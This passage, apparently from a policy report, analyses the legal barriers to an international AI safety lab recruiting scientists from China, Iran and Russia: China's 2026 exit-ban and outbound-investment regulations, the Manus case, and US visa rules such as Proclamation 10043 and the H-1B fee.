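The State Council, China's cabinet, published Order No. 841 on 31 July 2026, about six weeks before it took effect. Many of its nineteen articles are about foreigners and visa agents, and Song and Guan point out that it does not introduce a general duty to get approval before leaving. Three of the opening articles, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, matter to a scientist with a job offer abroad.

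Article 3 requires a traveller's reasons for going abroad to be true and lawful. Officials may question her and ask for documents and electronic data, which could presumably include her emails with the lab. Whoever writes her invitation letter is responsible for its contents and must help officials verify them. If she submits false material or makes a false statement, the authorities can refuse her travel documents or stop her leaving.

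Article 4 adds three grounds for an exit ban.

| What the person did | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers China's security and interests | A State Council department, or the provincial government where the person lives once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return |
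| Broke export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No length stated |

The technology ground applies only if the person has broken a rule and the breach may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan conclude that nobody can lose the right to leave solely because of their occupation or employer. The commerce ministry could bar the Hangzhou researcher from leaving if she sent controlled training code to a foreign friend last year, but this ground doesn't cover her if she has only applied for a job abroad.

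The safeguard in Article 4 of Order No. 841 is weaker than it looks. The breach it requires can be small, and once officials have found one, "may endanger" is a low bar. More importantly, the commerce ministry does not have to rely on the order. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already allows State Council departments to stop a citizen whose departure they believe may endanger national security or interests, even if there has been no violation. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note on the order by the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, treats Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. The wording of Article 4 does not support so wide a reading, but the older law allows such bans, so the result for the traveller may be the same.

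Article 4 also sets no end date for a ban on the technology ground and doesn't require anyone to review it, so a scientist can't tell how long she will be barred from leaving, as she could under either of the other two bans. According to a law firm's alert on the order, published in the National Law Review, the government had issued no implementing rules or guidance to fill the gaps.

Article 6 requires the authority that decides on a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The authority may withhold notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation "or similar matters". Song and Guan read the article as requiring notice before the ban applies, but the article sets no deadline. The exception would easily cover a case about AI technology. A scientist could then learn of her ban at the airport, where border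 officers will tell her only what the deciding authority has authorised.

### The formal ban and the informal list

Order No. 841 and the approval list that Bloomberg described are separate systems. A scientist under a formal ban should in principle get reasons and a way to appeal. Under the approval system, she has to ask for permission, and if it is withheld there may be no written decision to appeal.

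Song and Guan stress that an employer's approval does not prevent another authority from imposing a ban. The Hangzhou researcher's company could approve her departure, and the commerce ministry could still stop her. Conversely, someone who leaves without the approval Bloomberg describes has not, in theory, broken Order No. 841. It is unclear what would happen to that person in practice, and no responsible lab would encourage a candidate to leave without approval.

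According to Song and Guan, Order No. 841 does not automatically extend restrictions to the spouses and children of public officials. The family approvals that Bloomberg reported in September must therefore rest on some other authority, perhaps Article 12(5) or unpublished instructions.

China may also refuse to let a candidate leave on ordinary grounds unrelated to technology. Chongqing Municipal Government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026) lists people with unfinished criminal sentences, criminal suspects, people a court has barred from leaving because of an unsettled civil case, and employers who owe wages. A founder in a dispute with investors could fall under the civil ground.

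### Does the outbound investment order reach a lab?

State Council Order No. 837, in force since 1 July 2026, governs Chinese investment abroad, but its Article 13 can bear on a scientist's job offer. It bars investors from transferring technology whose export China prohibits, or restricted technology without permission, by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. These activities make up much of a research lab's daily work.

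Whether the article applies to a non-commercial lab depends on its opening words. In the Chinese text, which Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* prints with a translation, the ban applies to investors "when carrying out outbound investment activities". The law firm Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) also ties the article to outbound investment. The English version in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* omits the phrase, so a reader relying on it could wrongly conclude that the article covers every engineer who goes abroad.

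Order No. 837 defines outbound investment as acquiring ownership, control, management rights or similar interests in foreign enterprises, assets "and the like". An investor does this by contributing assets or equity or by providing financing or guarantees. If the Hangzhou researcher takes leave and the lab pays her salary, her company acquires nothing, so there is no investment. If her company keeps paying her while she works in Geneva, it still gains no rights in the lab, so this is probably not investment either.

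The doubtful case is a Chinese institute that gives the lab money or computers in return for a seat on its board. "Investors" include companies, other organisations and resident individuals, and a board seat could count as a management right. The lab might reply that it is a public research body, not an enterprise, but the words "and the like" leave officials room to disagree. The lab could avoid the problem by not giving board seats in return for contributions and by having the Chinese government join as a member state, since governments are not on the list of investors.

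Some commentary makes the order sound broader. *Chinese outbound investment regulations 2026*, by the consultancy Ecovis, lists joint research projects among the forbidden channels. Article 13 does not mention joint research, although a joint project will usually involve an activity it does mention.

The scientist is still subject to export control even if Order No. 837 does not cover her. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, the order creates no new approval regime for exports and relies on existing rules, which apply with or without an investment. The main list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, has covered some AI techniques since 2020, including certain systems for personalised recommendations. It is unlikely to cover a method for detecting deception in a model, but her employer's unpublished training methods are more of a worry.

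Companies may be cautious anyway. An investor that refuses to stop a prohibited investment risks a fine of up to one per cent of the sum invested, and the managers responsible risk personal fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Officials can also bar some violators from investing abroad for one to three years. A company lawyer who is unsure whether lending a researcher to Geneva counts as investment may simply advise against it.

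### The Manus case

Manus is an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it for US$2 billion, and the deal drew complaints in China about losing technology and talent. While investigating, Chinese officials barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. CISTEC dates the press reports of a ban on the chief executive to March 2026.

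In April China blocked the takeover, then ordered Meta to unwind it. According to The Next Web, the authorities also told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance in late April to refuse American capital in new funding rounds unless they had clearance. Several start-ups considered moving their legal home back to mainland China.

The bans came about six months before Order No. 841 took effect, so Beijing did not need the new order to keep AI founders in the country. The order's main effect is to let everyone else know that they can be barred from leaving, and on what grounds. The founders had already moved their company to Singapore, but that did not help them once they were within reach of Chinese border officers. Chinese scientists who work abroad face the same risk when they fly home for holidays.

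Manus is still an imperfect guide to how Beijing would treat a safety lab. Its founders were selling a company, with its engineers and technology, to a large American company. A lab that borrows one scientist, publishes its results and acquires no Chinese intellectual property takes far less from China. It is also unclear how much the case shaped the rules that followed. Bloomberg's sources said the travel curbs were not necessarily linked to it, and Geopolitechs notes that neither Order No. 837 nor its official explanation mentions any specific incident.

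### Beijing's reasons and the critics' reply

Chinese officials gave their reasons for Order No. 841 in a published question-and-answer session, reposted by the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026). As more citizens travel, they said, some go abroad under false pretences or fall for fraudulent job offers, and end up in illegal gambling or telephone scams. They said others transfer technology abroad illegally after they leave. AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) cites a post by the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online discussion in China. The post said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel.

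The scams are a real problem, which explains why Article 3 puts so much weight on honest paperwork. The United States shares China's concern about the knowledge engineers carry with them, and its deemed-export rule rests on that concern. According to the National Law Review, however, American rules control the release of technology to a person and generally leave the person free to move, whereas Order No. 841 allows China to stop the person from leaving.

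Critics mainly object to the vagueness. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told AsiaOne that officials now define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the "basic procedural protections promised in the text". The Next Web objects to the informal side, and considers a passport requirement an exit ban in practice, with no judge involved.

The officials' reassurance also doesn't address AI researchers' situation. It protects people who have done nothing illegal, but officials put people on the approval list because they are valuable. A scientist with a spotless record and a legitimate reason to travel can still have to wait for permission, and the better she is, the more likely that becomes.

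### How a lab would ask

The lab should first let the candidate explain her situation, in person if possible, since officials may later ask to see her messages. It needs to know whether her employer holds her passport, whether she reports her trips, whether anyone has told her she needs approval, and whether she manages staff at a public institution. If she doesn't know an answer and doesn't want to ask her employer yet, the lab should respect that, because asking may draw attention to her.

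Next, the request needs a Chinese sponsor. Bloomberg refers only to "relevant authorities", and there is no obvious public office where a foreign lab could apply. The employer is the natural place to start, since it has to release the scientist anyway and can find out whom to ask. Above the employer, the likely sponsor depends on where the scientist works. For staff of a private AI company or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, it would probably be the industry ministry. A professor at Tsinghua would go through the university and perhaps the education ministry. The commerce ministry would also have to agree if any controlled technology were involved.

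A senior sponsor matters because officials can get into serious trouble for approving a trip that ends in a leak, but lose nothing by refusing one that would have gone well. A request left to a junior office will therefore tend to be refused or delayed. If a minister wants Chinese scientists at the lab, officials also take a risk by refusing.

The employer also has to check what she may take with her. Song and Guan advise companies to review the technology before staff leave for long postings or joint research, keep written records and set clear limits on what the traveller may discuss. They warn that cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and even conversation could transfer controlled technology. A lab can simplify this review by assigning her to open-weight models and published methods. She should arrive with an empty laptop and no login to her old employer's systems.

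The lab then writes the invitation letter. Since the inviter answers for its accuracy under Article 3, the letter ought to state the project, the dates, who pays, where she will work and any planned travel to other countries, including the month in California. Leaving that month out to improve her chances would mislead officials and risk a refusal. Article 11 also sets fines for issuing false invitation letters, of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan for an individual and 10,000 to 50,000 for an organisation. Beijing would struggle to collect a fine from a lab in Geneva, but it could easily refuse the lab's later candidates.

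The letter also limits what work the lab can give her later. If it describes work on verification protocols and the lab moves her to tests of dangerous capabilities six months afterwards, the letter may look like a pretext. The lab should take any change of project to her sponsor first, which makes it harder for a research director to move people around.

It would be simpler for a lab to let the scientist's employer handle the Chinese paperwork than to use an agent in China. Order No. 841 requires such agents to register with the local immigration authority, and Song and Guan warn that overseas institutions may not provide these services inside China without a proper establishment there.

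### What a government agreement could settle

A letter to one employer solves one case. If the host government, or a group of member states, signed an agreement with Beijing, it could settle questions that no invitation letter can reach:

- Which Chinese office receives requests, and how many weeks it has to answer.
- That one approval covers the whole posting, including visits home and the flight back to the lab.
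- That the approval includes the scientist's spouse and children.
- Which research subjects both sides accept as open, so that working on them does not count as transferring technology.
- That work on an approved project, including publication of its results, is not an offence against China's security.

The second and last items would matter most to the scientist, and Beijing would probably find the last one hardest to grant. No ministry can promise that the security services will never investigate someone, and Article 6 would still permit silence in a security case. Even so, an official who wanted to punish a returning scientist would have to explain why the government had approved the work.

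A host country could negotiate such an agreement without waiting for a deal between Washington and Beijing, and could start with five or ten named posts.

### Recognising a refusal

A formal ban may come with a letter, but a refusal under the approval system probably won't. A scientist's employer may say it cannot spare her until the next model is finished. Her passport may be held for months, supposedly for renewal. Her request may go unanswered, which has the same effect as a rejection. She may write that she has decided to stay for family reasons, and the lab will have no way to tell whether that is true.

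A lab should therefore set a deadline, perhaps four months after the sponsor receives the request. If it has heard nothing by then, it should treat the silence as a refusal and offer the place to a reserve candidate. It should not press the scientist for the real reason or complain publicly on her behalf without her consent. If she was a borderline case for the list, a newspaper story about her could get her added to it.

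The lab should keep a private count of how many requests succeed, by type of employer. After twenty or thirty cases, it would know more about the approval system than it could learn from published reports. Unexplained delays at only one company suggest a problem with that company, while delays across employers suggest a decision made higher up.

### Going home, and leaving again

A scientist on the approval list presumably needs clearance for every trip out of China, so if she flew home for her sister's wedding eight months into her stay, she would have to apply again to return to the lab. Alternatively, she could stay away from China for two years and have her parents visit her, unless they also need approval. Either is a lot to ask of someone, and a lab should raise these issues before she accepts.

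Article 4 also allows China to ban a scientist from leaving for six months to three years, counted from the day she returns, if she committed unlawful acts abroad that endangered its security and interests. The article does not specify whose law she must have broken. If it means Chinese law, a scientist who broke the National Intelligence Law's secrecy duty by telling the lab that an agent had approached her might have committed such an act. Publishing a serious weakness in a Chinese company's model is harder to classify, because it may be lawful but could involve information the company regards as a trade secret.

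Chinese nationals whom the lab recruits in Zurich or Toronto never asked for permission to leave China, and taking a job abroad is not among the grounds in Article 4. Many of them will have left as students, with no controlled technology to transfer. But the approval list is based on importance, and two years in an international lab, with access to researchers from the leading American and European institutes, could turn an unknown postdoctoral researcher into someone Beijing would rather keep. If she then visited China, she might find that she needed approval to leave again.

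Changing citizenship removes part of the risk. Song and Guan explain that a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality, and that Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens. They warn that people who keep using their old Chinese identity card or passport are now easier to catch because officials can compare databases. Foreigners can also face exit bans in China, under different rules.

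In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Oxford doctoral student Alexander Yen warns ambitious scientists that returning to China "can mean losing the freedom to leave". He cites Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, weapons scientists who returned after 1949 and were persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. Their cases are weak evidence of how officials would treat an AI researcher in 2026, and the Manus founders are a closer precedent. Yen's warning holds without the historical cases, since Chinese officials can now restrict a private-sector researcher's travel because of what she knows.

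Nobody has yet returned from a posting to an international AI safety lab, so there is no record of how scientists fare afterward. The first few will take the greatest risk, and the lab owes them some protection. It can give each scientist a written record of her projects to show anyone who questions her at home, and it can keep her off work she would not want to describe. If she travels home and cannot get back, it can hold her post and pay her for at least six months, the length of the shortest fixed-term ban under Article 4. It should not ask her to keep working remotely from China, because that could breach export rules on both sides.

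## Getting a visa for the United States

If China lets the researcher from Hangzhou leave, she can start work in Geneva without an American visa, but she needs one for her planned month in California. If governments put the lab in the United States, nearly everyone it recruited abroad would need a visa. Chinese scientists would face Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump signed on 29 May 2020. Most Iranians would face a newer ban that depends only on their citizenship.

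### Whom Proclamation 10043 covers

The White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) runs to three pages, and its first section contains the rule. It suspends the entry of anyone who meets four conditions:

- She is a national of the People's Republic of China.
- She wants to enter on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors, including most visiting researchers).
- She is coming to study or do research, but not for an undergraduate degree.
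- She has a tie to an entity in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion.

The tie can be a current job, course of study, research project or source of funding. Past jobs, studies and research also count, with no time limit, so a bachelor's degree from 2009 weighs as much as a current job. The text does not mention past funding, so a scholarship that ended years ago should not be enough by itself.

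The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as Chinese actions to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* that other American documents define it differently. The Defense Department's definition, for example, concerns the merging of China's own military and civilian industries and does not mention foreign technology. Under the proclamation, a university that does weapons research using only Chinese technology might not be covered. But an applicant can hardly argue this, because nobody tells her what her university is alleged to have done.

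The rule screens by nationality and institution together. It covers a Chinese citizen working on AI who studied English literature at Beihang University, a Beijing institution with close ties to the defence industry. It does not cover a French engineer with a Beihang degree or a Chinese scientist who has become a Canadian citizen.

The order lets the Secretary of State decide whom it covers, "in his or her sole discretion", and lasts until a president ends it. The PIE News, a trade publication on international education, reported that Joe Biden kept it in force. In October 2026, Binghamton University's *Government Actions*, a guidance page for foreign students and scholars, still listed it among the current entry restrictions. The page warned that the State Department had not yet clearly defined the order's broad categories, more than six years after Trump signed it.

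### Exemptions a lab could use

The proclamation exempts permanent residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, members of the armed forces and their families, and people whose entry would help law enforcement. Few of the lab's candidates will belong to any of these groups, so the other three exemptions are more useful.

An applicant is exempt if the State and Homeland Security departments determine that her field involves information that "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion. Safety research that the lab will publish anyway seems a reasonable candidate for exemption. But a State Department fact sheet names AI among the covered fields, according to an immigration lawyer's analysis on the website Law and Border, and the departments have not published their list of exempt fields. They could exempt published work on verification protocols without changing the proclamation.

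Either department can also admit a person in the national interest. This suits a lab that wants a few named scientists, because an official can approve one person without setting a rule for everyone else. The request would need a sponsor in Washington, most obviously the American government's AI testing institute.

Finally, the order does not apply to people whom the United States must admit under an international agreement. If Washington signed a treaty that created the lab and guaranteed entry to its staff, Chinese scientists working there would be exempt wherever they had studied. A treaty would also open another route, because employees of recognised international organisations, such as the World Bank, enter on G-4 visas, which Proclamation 10043 does not mention.

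### Visa classes the order leaves alone

The order names only F and J visas. Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers in other visa classes "currently appear to be unaffected". The main alternatives are the H-1B visa for specialist workers, the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, and the B-1 visa for short business visits.

About 48,000 scholars from China were at American universities in the 2018–19 academic year. Among foreign scholars of all nationalities, about 71 per cent held J visas and 18 per cent H-1Bs. The J visa is popular partly because a university can issue the key document itself, whereas an H-1B or O-1 requires a petition to the immigration service. The order therefore covers the route that universities normally use, and using a different one takes more time and money.

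### Working out which institutions count

The State Department has not published its list of entities that support military-civil fusion, so applicants and their lawyers have to infer it from other sources. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest that publishing the list would help the Chinese government get around the rule.

People trying to work out which universities the order covers usually begin with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, that China's industry ministry supervises and that have long supplied graduates to the defence industry. They then check the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export licensing and by December 2020 included all seven. Zwetsloot and colleagues combined the two sources into a table of eleven civilian universities that the order probably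 covers. Two of the other four, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, specialise in communications and electronics, so an AI lab will often see them on applications.

For universities outside that group, applicants often consult the China Defence Universities Tracker. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, built this database to help foreign universities judge Chinese partners. It rates institutions by risk based on their military and security links, and many universities outside the Seven Sons have higher ratings. Law and Border treats a high rating as a sign that the State Department may count the university as covered. This is only a guess, since consular officers need not follow the institute's ratings.

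Zwetsloot and colleagues warned that a broader reading of the order would affect many more people, though they thought it was not being applied that way. A State Department paper says that more than 150 Chinese universities hold security credentials for classified weapons research, and Law and Border lists Tsinghua and Peking University among them. Those two universities employ many of the Chinese scientists a safety lab would most want.

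Funding may count too. The China Scholarship Council, a government body, supports at least 26,000 Chinese students in the United States each year, and some of its scholars have reported visa refusals. Employers are the hardest to assess. The State Department paper also describes industrial parks and research centres where civilian firms work with defence companies, so a start-up's business partners could matter as much as what it makes.

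### One applicant and three visas

Suppose a colleague of the Hangzhou researcher studied at Beihang and earned his doctorate at Tsinghua. A university in California offers him a two-year J-1 post on an interpretability project it shares with the lab.

He is a Chinese citizen applying for a J visa to do research. Beihang has been on the Entity List since 2001 and is one of the Seven Sons, so almost any version of the unpublished list would include it. It makes no difference that he left Beihang eight years ago or that Tsinghua is a less clear case. He could argue that interpretability work on open-weight models gives China nothing it cannot already download, but the officer's fact sheet names AI as a covered field. He should expect a refusal unless somebody in Washington supports a national-interest exemption.

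The interview may be short. KTVZ's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students could be hurting America more than Beijing* (2021) describes a 24-year-old named Wan who applied at the consulate in Guangzhou. The officer asked where he had gone to university and what he had studied. Wan named the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, another of the Seven Sons. A minute or two later, the officer refused him and handed him a paper stamped "PP10043".

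If the California university offers him the same post on an H-1B, Proclamation 10043 no longer applies. His Beihang degree does not automatically exclude him, although it will probably lead to a security review. The university also has to state on its petition whether the deemed-export rule requires it to get an export licence before sharing its technology with him. A consular officer can still refuse him if there is reason to believe he would illegally take controlled technology out of the country.

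The H-1B may also be expensive. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, and in September 2026 he extended it for a year. By then, more than 700 petitions had included the payment, according to Caldwell's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts had struck down the guidance for collecting it, and the government appealed. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that the government is not allowed to collect the payment during the appeal. But Mondaq's legal alert *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) warns that the immigration service may try to collect it under the new proclamation. A careful university would budget for the full amount, or $50,000 for each year of the post.

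In August 2026 the administration also proposed a fee of $103,265 on petitions subject to the annual H-1B cap. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so the fee would not affect the California post, but it would affect an AI company that wanted to hire him.

An O-1 visa avoids the cap and both fees. The university would have to show that he has extraordinary ability, with evidence such as major prizes, heavily cited papers or invitations to judge others' work. A famous professor can usually meet this standard, but many good researchers three years out of a doctorate cannot.

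The man would do the same work and learn the same things on any of the three visas. If his Beihang degree makes him dangerous, the order still lets him in by a slower and more expensive route, and if it doesn't, refusing him a J-1 protects nobody. The petition does give the government an extra check and makes an employer vouch for him, but the government could add such a check to J visas without banning anyone.

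The university may choose the visa class openly, but it must not hide the scientist's history. The proclamation makes anyone who evades it by fraud or misrepresentation a priority for deportation.

### How many people it has stopped

After Trump signed the order, press reports citing unnamed officials put the number affected at 3,000 to 5,000 people. The State Department had not confirmed the figure at the time, according to CSET's *Assessing Chinese Reactions to New U.S. Visa Policies*. To check it, Zwetsloot and colleagues collected employment reports from the eleven Chinese universities and estimated that 2,847 of their 2019 graduates had gone straight on to study in the United States. This was a minimum, since it missed people who had worked first or had ties to a suspect company. They settled, with low confidence, on 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 per cent of new Chinese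 students in American graduate programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

Official counts are lower.

| Period | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2020 | Over 1,000 visas revoked | Proclamation 10043 | Zwetsloot and colleagues |
| Fiscal 2021 | 1,964 visas refused | Proclamation 10043 | Law and Border |
| Fiscal 2022 | 1,764 applications found ineligible | All entry proclamations | State Department |
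| Fiscal 2023 | 1,209 applications found ineligible | All entry proclamations | State Department |
| Fiscal 2024 | 1,102 applications found ineligible | All entry proclamations | State Department |

American fiscal years begin in October. The last three rows come from the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, an annual table that groups all presidential orders suspending entry. Their figures are therefore upper limits for Proclamation 10043, and the true numbers may be much lower.

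Unlike the counts, the estimate by Zwetsloot and colleagues included people who would never apply because they expected a refusal, and they thought these might be the majority. A Beihang graduate who reads online about cases like Wan's and goes to Zurich instead will not appear in American statistics. The fall after 2021 could mean that officers became more lenient, but it could equally mean that the people most likely to be refused stopped applying.

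Applicants rarely overcome refusals under these orders. In fiscal 2022 to 2024, the State Department recorded 4,075 findings under them for temporary visas, and applicants overcame 246, about 6 per cent. This rate is rough because applicants can overcome a refusal in a later year.

These figures are a poor guide to the experienced researchers a lab would want. About three quarters of the affected students were probably master's students, and CSET found no data on where Chinese researchers with J visas had studied or worked. The best available guide is a survey of people who earned American doctorates in 2017. Of 5,624 Chinese citizens with first degrees from China, 546, or about one in ten, had studied at one of the eleven universities. If the government reads the order narrowly, a lab in the United States would be unable to get J visas for roughly that share of its Chinese applicants. The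 share would be far larger if the government counted every university with security credentials.

### Security review

An applicant whom the order does not exclude can still wait a long time. If an officer has doubts about someone in a technical field, the case goes to Washington for a check called Visas Mantis, which involves several agencies. The check is meant to identify people who might gain access to technology with military uses and export it illegally. Law and Border reports that the wait has at times exceeded a year, and that one client waited eight years. People who pass often get visas of limited validity, so they may face the same check on their next trip.

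The Hangzhou researcher might wait longer for her visa than she would spend in California. For a post with a fixed start date, a delay has much the same effect as a refusal, but it does not appear in the refusal statistics. Formal refusals on security grounds are rare. In fiscal 2024 the State Department found 136 temporary-visa applicants of all nationalities ineligible on its grounds of espionage, sabotage and technology transfer, and 18 applicants overcame such a finding.

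Other visa checks have expanded since 2025. Applicants for F and J visas must make their social media accounts public, and H-1B applicants have had to do so since December 2025, according to the Association of American Universities' *Policy Actions Aimed at International Students and Scholars* (2026). Chinese scientists who do this also make their accounts visible to officials in Beijing. Applicants must now interview in the country where they live. This helps people who have already left China. For example, a postdoctoral researcher in Zurich can apply in Switzerland without flying home and risking trouble when she tries to leave again.

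### The 2025 plan to revoke Chinese students' visas

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would begin revoking the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong, according to TRT World's *Rubio says US will begin revoking visas for Chinese students*. The country had 277,398 Chinese students in the 2023–24 academic year.

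Unlike Proclamation 10043, Rubio's plan considered what people study as well as where they had studied before. The plan could affect more than 100,000 students if officials counted all 18 of the government's critical technologies, according to *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work*, a commentary from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The party criterion could affect many senior scientists, because the Communist Party has about 100 million members, including many professors and institute directors.

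Revocations on that scale do not seem to have followed. By August 2025 Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 Chinese students, to the dismay of some of his supporters. The State Department said that month that it had revoked 6,000 student visas since January, and the total had reached 8,000 by January 2026. These totals cover all nationalities and do not show how many Chinese students lost visas because of their field or party ties. The department attributed the first 6,000 to overstays and alleged violations of the law.

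A lab should still take the threat of revocation seriously, because it can affect someone who is already settled in the United States. Losing a visa does not immediately end a person's legal stay, but if she leaves the country, she needs a new one to return. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a Beihang degree faces a similar risk even without a revocation. If her visa has expired and she flies home for a funeral, Proclamation 10043 can prevent her from returning, and China's approval system can prevent her from leaving China.

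### The blocked rule on fixed stays

Students and exchange visitors can normally stay for as long as their programme lasts. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a final rule that would limit them to the end date on their documents, up to four years. Anyone who needed longer would have to apply for an extension. According to The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026), the department argued that it could not properly monitor so many people, with more than 1.8 million student admissions in 2024, and that some had stayed on these visas for decades. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that the rule's limits on changing course or university had no legal basis.

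Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, reported that the visa changes had increased concern among Chinese students in the United States and those planning to go. A federal court in Massachusetts suspended the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*.

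The rule would have little effect on a scientist on a two-year post. It would matter more to doctoral students, including some of the lab's future staff, because their programmes often take five or six years and they would need the government's approval again midway through. A Chinese student in AI would have good reason to worry about that second review.

### Iranians and Russians

Proclamation 10998, which Trump signed on 16 December 2025, suspends all immigrant and temporary visas for Iranian citizens from 1 January 2026, with a few exceptions. It extended a June 2025 ban that already included Iran. Changing from a J-1 to an H-1B doesn't help, because the ban covers both.

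The exceptions include US permanent residents, holders of some diplomatic and official visas, people whose entry serves the national interest, and dual nationals who apply with a passport from a country outside the ban, according to NDTV Profit's *US Tightens Borders In 2026*. The ban depends on citizenship, not place of birth, so an Iranian-born engineer who has become a German citizen can apply on her German passport, but her brother, a permanent resident of Germany with only an Iranian passport, cannot. The diplomatic exception might help a lab with treaty status if its staff qualified for official visas.

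Iranians who already had valid visas when the ban took effect kept them, but the University at Buffalo advises affected students not to travel abroad. The immigration service stopped processing applications from citizens of the listed countries who were already in the United States, then resumed after a federal court found the pause unlawful on 5 June 2026. Iranians faced narrower limits before the ban. In fiscal 2024, the State Department found 80 of them ineligible for visas under a law aimed at Iranian citizens who study in certain energy-related fields.

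Russia is on neither list. Russian scientists can apply for any visa, although those in sensitive subjects will likely face a security review. The United States therefore bars nearly all Iranians, bars Chinese applicants tied to some institutions from two visa classes, and has no formal ban on Russians. The severity of these restrictions has little to do with how much each country could contribute to AI safety research, since China has far more to offer than the other two.

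### Why the courts have not ended it

Binghamton University's page lists the court order against the fixed-stay rule but none against Proclamation 10043, which remains in force. Suing over the proclamation is difficult because American courts generally do not review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court also upheld an earlier travel ban that relied on the same power over entry. The proclamation states that it creates no enforceable rights, and because refused applicants have never seen the list officials use, they cannot show that officials misread it.

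Courts have been divided over Trump's more recent orders. In June 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs blocked a proclamation that barred foreign students from entering to attend Harvard, after the university sued. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell upheld the H-1B payment because Congress had given the president broad authority to restrict entry. The Massachusetts ruling on the same payment struck down the guidance for implementing it. These cases suggest that a challenge to Proclamation 10043 would have the best chance if an American university brought it and attacked the State Department's unpublished procedures rather than the president's power to issue the order.

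### The government's case and the universities' reply

Trump's stated reason for the proclamation is that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect intellectual property for the Chinese military. In 2018 the State Department complained to the Senate that it lacked adequate powers to refuse Chinese students and researchers it considered risky. It later called the proclamation "focused, moderate, and nuanced", a compromise between unrestricted entry and a general ban.

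Some groups want to go much further. *Espionage 101*, an opinion piece from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, argues that Communist Party bodies recruit Chinese students through national pride, ethnic identity and money. The piece shows that people in Washington worry about such recruitment, but not how often it succeeds.

Law and Border's main objection is that the rule doesn't match its justification. The government promised in a fact sheet that students who came for legitimate reasons would not be affected, yet the rule excludes people because of where they studied, without evidence that they did anything wrong. The lawyer has also seen existing security checks catch scientists who had hidden their ties to the Chinese military. These cases confirm that the danger is real, but they also suggest that individual checks can find such people without a ban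 on whole universities.

Universities add that the United States is losing talent. The Association of American Universities reports that new international enrolment fell by 17 per cent in 2025–26. It attributes the fall to a series of policies and to hostile rhetoric, and the figure covers every nationality, so the drop is weak evidence of Proclamation 10043's effect. The universities also have a financial interest, because foreign students pay high fees. Anja Manuel and Kathleen Hicks, American security experts whom Zwetsloot and colleagues quote, think the proclamation makes "perfect sense" if officials read it narrowly, but that a broad reading would drive talent to China and other competitors.

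No published study has measured how much technology transfer the order has prevented, and Zwetsloot and colleagues decline to judge whether it works. The rationale for the order is strongest when a Beihang graduate wants to join a laboratory that works on something like missile guidance. It is weak when the graduate would join the open tier of a safety lab, because that tier publishes its results.

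### Planning the month in California

The Hangzhou researcher's chances depend on where she studied. If she attended one of the eleven universities, she should not count on a J visa. If her only degree is from Tsinghua, the order probably doesn't cover her, but she should expect a security review and apply many months ahead. Once she lives in Switzerland, she should apply from there. A B-1 visa would let her attend meetings and discuss results in California, but not work there as part of the partner's team.

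The simplest solution is for the Americans to travel to Geneva. A European lab should not require travel to the United States for any post, and it should hold project meetings where all its staff can attend. A lab in the United States would need a budget for H-1B and O-1 petitions and a sponsor in Washington for national-interest exemptions. Some of its best Chinese candidates would still decide not to apply.

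## What working with Chinese colleagues can cost researchers in America

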